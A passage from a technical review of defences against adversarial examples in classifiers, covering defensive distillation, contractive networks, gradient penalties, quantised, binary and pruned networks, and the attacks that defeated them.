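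Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the revised method, so its robustness remains uncertain. Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro (2023), in *Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm*, reused its dropout-based uncertainty estimate in a traffic-sign classifier. They mainly wanted to protect the training data from tampering, and added a network that removes noise from the images before training. They tested only the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, and adapted neither attack to the defence.

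### Adding a third network

Mandal and Guo (2023), in *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, added an "assistant" network between the two used in defensive distillation. The assistant learns from the first network's soft labels, then supplies the soft labels for training the final network. Earlier researchers had used assistants of intermediate size to help a small network learn from a much larger one. Mandal and Guo's three networks all have the same architecture, so that reason for using an assistant does not apply. They also acknowledge that, with enough data and training, each network should converge to the one before it.

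Mandal and Guo trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at temperatures from 1 to 40, then measured the average change Carlini and Wagner's three attacks needed to fool each one. These attacks were a much harder test than JSMA because they had already defeated ordinary distillation. In most cases, fooling the final network took larger changes than fooling the assistant or the first network, and a chain of further networks increased the required change again. Mandal and Guo describe the gain from longer chains as noticeable but not huge.

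They did not try a transfer attack, and they set κ to 0, so the adversarial examples only just crossed the decision boundary. They conclude only that modern attacks are very effective and that in most cases distillation "cannot provide substantial defense". One of their measurements also supports the view that temperature causes the tiny gradients. The share of images with gradients below 10⁻¹⁰ rose with the training temperature even in the first networks, which had learned from hard labels alone.

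### Malware and text

Outside image recognition, attackers often cannot make small changes to an input. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained networks to detect malicious Android apps from 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests access to the camera. To keep the app working, their attacker could add up to 20 features but not remove any. Like JSMA, the attack chose features by their slopes, repeatedly picking the one with the largest slope for the probability that the app was harmless.

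The attack disguised 63% to 69% of the malware that undistilled networks with two layers of 200 neurons had previously detected. Distillation reduced this to about 40%, and to 38.5% in the best case. It also made the networks miss considerably more unaltered malware, and the 40% does not include those misses. Grosse and colleagues noted that the improvement was much smaller than on images.

The attack was not adapted to distillation, and some of the improvement may have come from rounding. With two classes, the slope of the harmless class's probability for feature j is

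∂q₀/∂xⱼ = q₀q₁ · (∂z₀/∂xⱼ − ∂z₁/∂xⱼ)

The factor q₀q₁ is the same for every feature, so the network's confidence does not affect which feature the attack selects unless the slopes round to zero, in which case the attack stops. Grosse and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so their results do not distinguish the effect of rounding from that of a real change in the network's boundaries.

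*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017) tested distillation on classifiers that analyse a program's behaviour as it runs. Adversarial changes had much less effect on a network distilled at T = 10. This resembles the early results on images, where a higher temperature also made existing attacks fail.

Distillation gave text classifiers almost no protection. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to sort news articles into four categories and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their attack used the gradient to rank the words by importance, then deleted, replaced or added words in that order. In one example, replacing "team" with "eventing" changed an article's predicted category from entertainment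 to sport.

| Measure | News, undistilled | News, distilled | Reviews, undistilled | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 75.9 | 72.8–74.4 | 88.5 | 78.0–82.5 |
| Success of direct attack (%) | 98.2 | 97.2–98.1 | 98.4 | 96.1–97.4 |
| Average number of word changes | 3.52 | 3.94–4.47 | 14.76 | 17.31–19.29 |
| Success of transferred examples (%) | 36.9 | 32.3–33.7 | 25.0 | 19.9–25.3 |

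The ranges cover distillation temperatures from 10 to 40. The transferred examples came from an undistilled network, and the undistilled columns show how often they fooled another network of the same kind. On the reviews, distillation reduced accuracy by at least 6 percentage points while barely affecting the attack.

Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking had little effect because the attack uses gradients only to rank words and never adds them to the input. A simpler explanation may be that their distilled networks had little gradient masking to begin with. They describe training the first network "as usual" and raising the temperature only to produce the soft labels. The original method also trains the first network at a high temperature, which makes its logits large. A second network that copies ordinary logits is unlikely to develop large ones.

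### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test attacks against defensive distillation and build new defences on it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of systems that learn by trial and error, concludes that distillation needs to be combined with other methods, such as adversarial training. It also warns that distillation may leave a network vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients. This understates the problem, because Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded using gradients.

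Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked apps that manage mobile phone networks, including one that identifies radio interference and one that saves power. The attacker records an app's inputs and decisions and trains a substitute on them, much as Papernot and colleagues did. Some of these apps have to respond within a second, which leaves little time to compute a new change for every input, so Gajjar and colleagues also computed single changes that work on many inputs.

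They report that the attack remained effective against both defensive distillation and adversarial training. They adapted it to the timing and data access of phone networks but not to distillation, so this is another transfer attack that overcame distillation without being designed to.

In 2026, Naseem and colleagues described a method that averages the logits of several distilled networks. They report lower attack success on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They tested the method with the fast gradient sign method, two iterative versions of it, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack was a strong test of the original defensive distillation, but Naseem and colleagues' threat model does not include an attack designed for the ensemble. Averaging the logits also does not hide the ensemble's answers, so an attacker could train a substitute network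 on them without using the ensemble's gradients.

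## Contractive networks: penalising sensitivity layer by layer

Distillation mainly changes the scale of a network's outputs, whereas a contractive network is meant to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. Its training penalises each layer for responding strongly to small changes in the layer before. Gu and Rigazio (2014) proposed the method in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, about a year before defensive distillation appeared. They had first tried to remove the adversarial changes from the image, but an attack on the removal step and the network together showed that this was not enough.

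### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Gu and Rigazio trained four MNIST classifiers: two fully connected networks, one built on an autoencoder and one convolutional network. They ran a simplified L-BFGS attack on each, using one constant c per network instead of searching for the best c for each image. Error rates rose from 2% or less to at least 99.6%.

Blurring the images with a simple filter reduced the convolutional network's error on adversarial examples from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on non-adversarial images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

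An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, worked much better. Gu and Rigazio's reduced 784 pixels to 128 numbers and expanded them again. They trained it to turn adversarial examples back into the original images and to leave unaltered images as they were. With the autoencoder in front, the classifiers got 2.2% to 2.7% of the adversarial examples wrong. When the autoencoder had been trained on examples made for a different classifier, the error was still at most 9.2%. They also trained a denoising autoencoder with random noise and no adversarial examples, and the best version reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

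But Gu and Rigazio had computed all these adversarial examples for the classifier alone. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a deeper network, and an attacker can follow gradients through both parts. When they attacked the combination, in an early adaptive attack, the defended system looked weaker than the undefended one. The average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional network, and by at least 41% for each of the others.

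Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had learned nothing about the classification task. They concluded that a defender should train the whole network at once and make resistance to small changes part of the training objective.

The paper defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, but the values it reports are probably root mean squares. If 0.095 were a mean square, the typical change would be 0.31 per pixel, about five times what Szegedy and colleagues needed with the same kind of attack.

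### From the whole Jacobian to a sum over layers

The penalty comes from the contractive autoencoder, whose training keeps the slopes of its hidden units small so that similar inputs get similar codes. For a classifier with input x, output y and training loss J, Gu and Rigazio's ideal objective was

J + λ · ‖∂y/∂x‖

Here ∂y/∂x is the Jacobian of the whole network, and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm). The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on this objective requires the slope of every output with respect to every pixel, and then the effect of every weight on those slopes. Gu and Rigazio considered this too expensive and used a sum over the layers instead:

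J + Σₖ λₖ · ‖∂hₖ/∂hₖ₋₁‖

In this formula h₀ is the image, hₖ is the output of layer k, and the last h is y. Each term depends on the slopes of a single layer, which are easy to compute. If unit i of a fully connected layer has incoming weights Wᵢ and applies the function φ to their weighted sum zᵢ, the squared norm for the layer is

Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖²

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) averages this expression over the layers and uses it as a general-purpose penalty, which takes three extra lines of code. In 960 training runs comparing six options, average accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty and 76.27% with none. Martnishn tested the penalty on noisy data but not against attacks.

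The sum over layers limits the whole Jacobian because of the chain rule. For two layers,

∂y/∂x = ∂y/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂x

and the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. Suppose a network has two pixels, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit responds to the first pixel with a slope of 3, and the second unit responds to the second pixel with a slope of 4, so the first layer's norm is 5. The output responds to the two units with slopes of 1.2 and 1.6, so the second layer's norm is 2. The output's slopes with respect to the pixels are 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 and 4 × 1.6 = 6.4. Their norm is 7.3, which is below the limit of 5 × 2 = 10.

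If training halves every slope in both layers, the sum of the two norms also halves, from 7 to 3.5, but the norm of the whole Jacobian falls to a quarter, from 7.3 to 1.8. In general, if the norms of k layers add up to S, the norm of the whole Jacobian is at most (S/k)ᵏ.

A network can have a low overall sensitivity even if some of its layers are highly sensitive. A layer with a slope of 10 followed by one with a slope of 0.1 gives an overall slope of 1, the same as two layers with slopes of 1, but the slopes add up to 10.1 instead of 2. The penalty therefore discourages a network from magnifying a faint detail in an early layer, even if later layers keep the output stable. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that this limits the network's capacity and may miss the best solution to the original objective. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a tension between the classification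 loss, which requires the network to keep useful information about the input, and the penalty, which encourages it to discard information.

The penalty contracts the distance between similar inputs as they pass through the layers. The network keeps all its layers and weights, unlike a pruned network.

### Results on MNIST

Gu and Rigazio trained the same four classifiers with the penalty until they were nearly as accurate as the originals. The columns for distortion show the average change the attack made to each image:

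| Classifier | Test error, original (%) | Test error, contractive (%) | Distortion, original | Distortion, with autoencoder | Distortion, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

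The attack still fooled the contractive networks on every image, but the changes had to be 8% to 27% larger. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) calls the required noise "considerably higher", which overstates the increase. Distillation increased the distances on MNIST by a similar amount, and Carlini and Wagner saw almost no value in it.

Training with random noise gave most of the benefit of the contractive penalty. Gu and Rigazio trained the fully connected network with 200 units per layer on noisy images and also added noise to its hidden layers. The distortion rose from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty, and the test error was 2.0% with either method. This similarity is expected, because training with very faint Gaussian noise on the input is mathematically equivalent to penalising the whole Jacobian. Combining the penalty with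 input noise raised the distortion to 0.108 and the error to 2.2%.

The evidence is also limited to one attack. A single c that works for 99% of the images makes larger changes than necessary to many of them, so these averages overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says that contractive networks were reasonably robust to L-BFGS, but that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

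### Sensitivity and scale

The results on MNIST were modest, but the penalty targets a quantity that matters more than the size of the gradient at the image. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. Applied to logits, it states that if the correct class leads by m, and this lead can never fall faster than L per unit of distance, then

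‖δ‖ ≥ m/L

In the earlier example, the lead is 5 and falls by 50 per unit, so this distance is 0.1. Distillation multiplies both the lead and its slope by 100, which leaves the distance unchanged. A successful contractive penalty would reduce the slope to 25 and keep the lead at 5, doubling the distance to 0.2.

If the penalty halves the slopes but the lead also falls by half, the guaranteed distance stays the same. The penalty works only when training can reduce the slopes by a larger proportion than the lead. The classification loss helps because it rises when the lead shrinks. Finlay and Oberman give distillation as an example of a method that makes gradients small without increasing the guaranteed distance.

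### Penalising the gradient of the loss

A cheaper way to control the whole network is to penalise only the slope of the loss. Drucker and LeCun introduced this in 1992 as "double backpropagation", to help networks generalise. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) credits Ororbia and colleagues with rediscovering the formula as a defence, although they implemented only an approximation. Ross and Doshi-Velez then computed it exactly and compared it with distillation. Their objective was

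J + λ · ‖∇ₓJ‖²

The loss is a single number, so it has only one slope per pixel, and individual layers can have any sensitivity. The program first calculates the slopes for the pixels, then differentiates that calculation with respect to the weights. This made each training step slightly more than twice as long, while adversarial training made it about three times as long.

A network could keep this penalty low by masking its gradients with very large logits, as a distilled network does. Ross and Doshi-Velez's measurements suggest that their networks did not do this. Their networks gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than the other networks did, and their gradients for targeted and untargeted attacks were similar in size, whereas the distilled networks' gradients were not.

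The penalised networks resisted single-step attacks computed on other networks, and generally did better than adversarially trained networks when pixels changed by more than 0.3. They were more vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients. Adversarial examples computed on them fooled all the other networks, so a penalised network would make a good substitute model for a transfer attack.

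Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to identify images that had fooled each network. For MNIST digits altered with JSMA, people agreed with the network's wrong answer for 16.4% of the images made for the penalised network, 2.0% of those made for an undefended network and none of those made for a distilled one. To fool the penalised network, the attack sometimes had to make the digit look like another digit to people too. This was a small pilot study, and on house numbers the penalised network's advantage over the undefended one was much smaller (46.3% against 40.0%).

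### Gradient penalties under stronger attacks

Finlay and Oberman tested the idea with four attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted the closest adversarial example that any of them found. The attacks included PGD, one of Carlini and Wagner's, and one that uses no gradients. The penalty was the square of the sum of the absolute slopes, because that sum determines how much an L∞ attack can raise the loss in a single small step. The error rates were:

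| Training | Unaltered images (%) | Changes up to 2/255 (%) | Changes up to 8/255 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |

The penalised network classified 41% of the images correctly at 8/255, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. The better of the two adversarially trained networks was 12.7 percentage points ahead of the penalised one at 8/255, although Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. The adversarially trained network also had a much higher error on unaltered images. On ImageNet, where they used a penalty designed for L2 attacks, the network's top five answers omitted the correct class for 95.93% of the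 images at 8/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results on ImageNet with a newer type of network, the Swin Transformer. They tested it with AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks that *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes as a standard test. With changes of up to 4/255, the penalised network classified 51.58% of images correctly, compared with 56.12% for an adversarially trained network and 0% for one trained in the ordinary way. Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training.

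They traced much of the improvement to the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. The common ReLU function returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU is similar but smooth. In ResNet-50 networks, replacing ReLU with GELU raised the penalised network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.82% to 30.00%, but raised the adversarially trained network's only from 31.60% to 32.64%.

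A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so a small slope at the training image does not limit the slope on the next piece. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues add that these jumps in slope between pieces make the penalty hard to minimise by gradient descent. Finlay and Oberman still made ReLU networks more robust, perhaps because they estimated the slope from the loss at two separate points, and that estimate is affected by any jump between them.

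Stronger penalties eventually reduce accuracy too much. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4, accuracy under attack rose by 0.9 points, to 52.48%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 1.5 points. At the extreme, a network whose output had no slope anywhere would give every image the same answer.

Gu and Rigazio's original objective has become more practical. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) estimates a norm of the whole input–output Jacobian without constructing the matrix. The penalty adds almost nothing to training time if it is updated only once every few steps. The method improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, on unaltered images and under the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Both attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they are a weaker test than AutoAttack.

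## Pruned and quantised networks as defences

Manufacturers already prune and quantise networks to run them on phones and cameras. If compression also made networks harder to attack, defenders would gain robustness without the slower training that gradient penalties require. Several researchers reported such gains in 2017 and 2018. Later tests showed that much of the benefit from quantisation came from masked gradients, while results for pruning still conflict.

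### Why a smaller network might resist attack

An attack adds up many small effects. In the linear example from the first section, changing 784 pixels by 0.1 raised a score by 3.9, because the weights had an average size of 0.05. If pruning removed 90% of those weights at random, the same change would raise the score by only about 0.39. Real pruning reduces the effect by less, because it deletes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the sum, and retraining can then enlarge the others. Pruning may also reduce the correct class's lead over the others.

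The argument for quantisation is that rounding absorbs small changes. *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Rakin, Yi and colleagues, 2018) proposed rounding the output of every activation layer to a few levels so that a perturbation would not grow as it passed through the network.

Suppose a unit's output lies between 0 and 6 and the network stores it with 2 bits, rounding it to 0, 2, 4 or 6. If an attack raises the output from 2.4 to 2.7, both values round to 2 and the next layer receives no change. But if the attack raises it from 2.9 to 3.2, the rounded value goes from 2 to 4, so a change of 0.3 becomes a change of 2. Through a weight of 0.5, this adds 1.0 to a unit in the next layer instead of 0.15, which may be enough to push that unit over a rounding threshold too.

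Rounding does not reduce the average change when outputs are spread evenly between the thresholds. Raising 100 such outputs by 0.3 pushes about 15 of them over a threshold, and each of those jumps by 2, so the average change is still 0.3. Rounding increases the L2 distance from 3.0 to about 7.7 because it concentrates the change in fewer units. It helps more when most outputs are far from a threshold, as in a ReLU network, where many outputs are zero.

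### Error amplification

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured both effects in a large convolutional network. They took 128 CIFAR-10 images, made adversarial versions with budgets from 1 to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and compared the outputs of the first convolutional layer with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding brought the outputs for the original and adversarial images closer together when the budget was small, but pushed them further apart when the budget was above about 3 levels, which includes the budget of 8 that attackers commonly use.

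The problem gets worse in deeper layers because a network's layers usually enlarge a perturbation. One that is too small to cross a threshold in the first layer may be large enough in the tenth. If each layer multiplied it by 1.3, ten layers would multiply it by almost 14. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification, and found it was more severe when the network used fewer bits. Rounding the weights introduces another error, which can also grow from layer to layer, according to *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021).

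To prevent amplification, Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

J + (β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, the layer keeps the length of every change the same. The aim is similar to that of a contractive network, but the penalty depends only on the weights. They called the combination of this penalty with rounded activations defensive quantisation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with and without an attack by the fast gradient sign method at 8/255:

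| Bits per activation | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

Ordinary quantisation to 5 bits caused almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images but lowered accuracy under attack by 9 percentage points, so a manufacturer who tested only on unaltered images would miss the damage. With the penalty, quantised networks did slightly better under attack than the full-precision one. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 49.1%, while rounding added at most 2.7 points.

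A stronger attack removed nearly all of the benefit. Under ten steps of PGD with the same budget, a network with defensive quantisation classified 4% of the images correctly, compared with 1% for an undefended network. When Lin and colleagues computed the PGD attack on a separate network and transferred it, the defended network classified 50% correctly and the undefended one 64%, yet they wrote that their method consistently improved robustness to transferred attacks. They were right that it showed no sign of gradient masking, since the direct attack was far more effective than the transferred one.

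Rounding the input image did not help much either. In the same tests, a defence that reduced images to 5 bits per colour and smoothed them had 2% accuracy under PGD. Compressing the input can even help an attacker. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that attacks on an image's compressed representation were substantially more effective than attacks on its pixels with the same nominal budget. They argue that compression discards information and so reduces the margins between classes.

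### Quantised activations and the tanh function

Rakin and colleagues had reported much better results than these. Their method passes each activation through the tanh function, which squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and then rounds it. With 2 bits, the possible outputs are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. In a second version, the network learns the thresholds between levels during training. They combined each version with adversarial training and compared it with an adversarially trained full-precision network.

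On CIFAR-10, the 2-bit network with learned thresholds classified 79.83% of the images correctly under PGD, compared with 48.70% for the full-precision network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 1.8 points lower. Neither Carlini and Wagner's attack nor ZOO ever succeeded against the 2-bit network. ZOO, which estimates the gradient by changing pixels slightly and observing the output scores, succeeded on 81.75% of images against the full-precision network.

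Several of these results suggest that the attacks failed because they lacked a usable gradient, not because the network was robust. The single-step attack, which reduced accuracy to 76.37%, did more damage than the many-step PGD. Examples transferred from a separately trained VGG-16 network did even more damage, reducing accuracy to 60.46%. Rakin and colleagues explained that ZOO failed because the rounding prevented it from estimating the gradient from small test changes. They counted this as a success for the defence, but it doesn't show that the network would resist an attack that avoids this problem.

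Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed thresholds and obtained almost the same accuracy under direct attack. They also tested a network that used ReLU6, which clips activations to between 0 and 6, instead of tanh. All three networks in the table had adversarial training:

| Activations | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Direct PGD attack (%) | Transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47 | 50.51 | 65.58 |
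| 2-bit with tanh | 81.60 | 71.03 | 61.57 |
| 2-bit with ReLU6 | 78.97 | 48.90 | 59.44 |

Only the tanh network did better under direct attack, and it was also the only one for which the transferred attack was more effective than the direct one. The tanh function flattens out for large inputs (its slope at 5 is about 0.0002), so gradients that pass through it can become very small. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but researchers usually get around this with the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope as 1 when computing gradients. The ReLU6 network, which used rounding without tanh, was slightly less robust than the full-precision network under both attacks, so rounding contributed little without tanh.

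### Binary networks

The most extreme form of quantisation limits each weight, and often each activation, to −1 or 1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, expected such networks to resist attack because they are less linear than ordinary ones and hard to train by gradient descent. They tested convolutional networks on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method and a change of 0.3 per pixel, both directly and through a substitute trained on each network's answers. The accuracies for their largest networks were:

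| Network | Direct attack (%) | Attack through a substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 73 |
| Binary | 78 | 39 |
| Binary with learned scaling | 16 | 54 |

The plain binary network looked by far the most robust under direct attack but was the least robust when the attacker used a substitute model. Galloway and colleagues traced part of the difference to the size of the logits. Weights of ±1 are much larger than typical full-precision weights, and in the smallest network these weights made the logits about four times larger. Galloway and colleagues compared this with defensive distillation, where large logits also saturate the softmax.

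A factor of four is small compared with the 83-fold increase that Carlini and Wagner measured after distillation, but it can raise a lead of 5 to 20, at which the correct class's slope already rounds to zero in standard 32-bit code. The scaled network in the last row multiplies its hidden activations by a small learned factor to counteract this growth. With this scaling, the apparent robustness to the direct attack disappeared, although the error rate on unaltered images was lower than the plain binary network's.

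Galloway and colleagues also described a second kind of masking, caused by the jumps in a binary unit's output. They repeated the toy experiment in which Papernot and colleagues had trained a network to compute logical AND, but made one hidden layer binary. The slopes now had sharp peaks and gave an attacker little useful direction. This may explain why the plain binary network still had 19% accuracy after 1,000 steps of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, whereas the full-precision networks had fallen to zero much earlier.

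Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, overcame most of the masking by rescaling the logits, as Carlini and Wagner had done for distillation. They multiplied the logits by a positive number β, which changes the gradient of the loss to

β · (q − y) · ∂z/∂x

where q now stands for the probabilities after rescaling. Too large a β leaves the softmax saturated, while too small a β makes the gradient tiny because β is also a factor in it. They tried two ways of finding a suitable value.

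The simpler method sets β to the inverse of the average amount by which the network stretches changes to its input. It then lowers β if needed to keep the probability of the correct class below 0.99. With ten classes, this is guaranteed if the gap between the highest and lowest logits is less than 6.8 after rescaling, so a β below 0.068 is enough for logits that span a range of 100. The other method chooses β separately for each image to maximise the second derivatives of the loss, because large second derivatives mean that the gradient responds to small changes in the image.

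They tested PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the results for the simpler method, and the other method gave almost identical figures:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary PGD (%) | Accuracy, rescaled PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57 | 0.03 |
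| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01 | 0.01 |

Repeating the ordinary attack from 20 random starting points was much less effective, lowering the last network's accuracy only to 59.26%. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, an attack using a loss on the logits also brought accuracy to zero, without any rescaling. When the activations were binary too, accuracy was 4.57% under this attack and 21.45% under one that used no gradients.

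An attacker can also avoid gradients by treating the search for adversarial examples as a combinatorial problem, as *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) proposed. Gupta and Ajanthan note that this approach does not scale and was tested only on small networks on MNIST.

Binary weights do not always mask gradients. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and include scaling factors in between. Gupta and Ajanthan report that these networks showed no masking and that ordinary attacks already succeeded completely. This fits the results for scaled MNIST networks, where correcting the size of the activations was enough to expose the vulnerability.

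### Sparse networks

The case for pruning depends less on gradient masking. *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (2018) reported that attacks modelled on the fast gradient sign method and JSMA succeeded less often the more a network was compressed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues tried to explain such results mathematically in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018).

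They began with linear classifiers, where the effect of pruning depends on the distance measure. An L∞ attack that can change each input by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An L2 attack can lower it by at most the Euclidean length of the change times that of the weights. If a classifier has one weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.05, deleting the small weights reduces the sum from 6 to 1 but the length only from 1.12 to 1. Pruning should therefore help against L∞ attacks, provided the score itself does not fall too much, but do little against L2 attacks. Their results on MNIST matched this prediction.

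For deep networks, Guo and colleagues proved that an upper limit on the expected sensitivity falls as the network becomes sparser. The theorem assumes that pruning deletes each weight independently at random, but in their experiments they deleted the smallest weights and retrained the rest. In the proof sketch, the limit falls because pruning might cut off every unit in the last hidden layer, which would make the output constant. If pruning deletes 90% of the weights, a unit with 100 inputs loses all of them with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The chance of cutting off a whole layer of such units is negligible, so the theorem predicts almost no gain for a network of realistic size.

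The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues repeatedly pruned and retrained four kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked them with two versions of the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Robustness increased with sparsity up to a point and then dropped sharply, sometimes before accuracy on unaltered images did. They saw the same pattern when they encouraged more units to output zero. In a small MNIST network, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as the share of these outputs at zero increased from 45% to 76%, then fell to 21.0% when the share reached 95%.

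They also tested two heavily pruned networks from earlier work by two of the same researchers and a colleague. One, with 98.2% of its weights removed, was more accurate than its dense original under the fast gradient sign method (38.2% against 26.6%), but DeepFool could fool it with a smaller average L2 change (1.11 against 1.39). The other, with 99.1% removed, did worse on both tests.

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the conflicting evidence in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. In 2018, Wang and collaborators found that pruned networks were less robust than their originals under the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and that neither the pruned nor the original networks could withstand PGD. Two other studies, one by Jordao and Pedrini and one by Guo and colleagues, found that pruning improved robustness, but neither reported results for PGD.

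Attack strength therefore explains part of the disagreement, because a network can gain several points against a single-step attack and still have no useful protection against a stronger one. It cannot explain why Wang and Guo reached opposite conclusions with the fast gradient sign method. Pavlitska and colleagues point to retraining, which both favourable studies used after pruning. The amount of pruning also matters, and the review found fairly consistent evidence that robustness falls before accuracy once compression passes a critical level.

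The review reports conflicting results on quantisation without adversarial training, a negative one from Lin and colleagues and a positive one from Wijayanto and collaborators. It lists Rakin and colleagues' improvement as a benefit but omits the later evidence of masking and Gupta and Ajanthan's attack, so its summary is too favourable to quantisation.

### Transfer between full and compressed networks

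A company might publish a full network and sell devices that run a compressed version, or keep the full network secret and ship only the compressed one. Either way, an attacker can try a transfer attack from one to the other. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) tested transfer in both directions, as well as direct attacks on compressed networks.

They pruned and quantised one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, retrained them, and attacked them with DeepFool and two iterative versions of the fast gradient method. They chose attacks that transfer poorly, to find a lower limit on the risk. Only 7% of DeepFool's examples transferred between two MNIST networks trained from different random starting points, compared with 60% for CIFAR-10.

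After moderate pruning, adversarial examples still transferred in both directions between the full and pruned networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pruning mostly removes weights with little influence, so the pruned network keeps much of the original's structure. Examples made on the full network were slightly less effective against networks pruned just enough to stop overfitting. In their results section, Zhao and colleagues report that examples made on very sparse networks did not work on the full network, but in their conclusion they state that such examples did. These very sparse networks had usually lost too much accuracy to be useful.

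Quantisation above 8 bits made little difference to transfer. At 4 bits, transfer generally became slightly harder, which the researchers attribute mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format had only one bit for the whole-number part of each value, so it cut off large weights and activations. An attack that relied on driving one activation very high in the full network could not do the same in the compressed one. Quantisation hindered DeepFool more than it did the other attacks, because DeepFool's very small changes may not reach the next rounding level.

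Compression gives a company little protection against someone who buys its cheapest device and takes it apart. An attack developed on that device may also work on the full network and on other products derived from that network.

### How compressibility can create vulnerability

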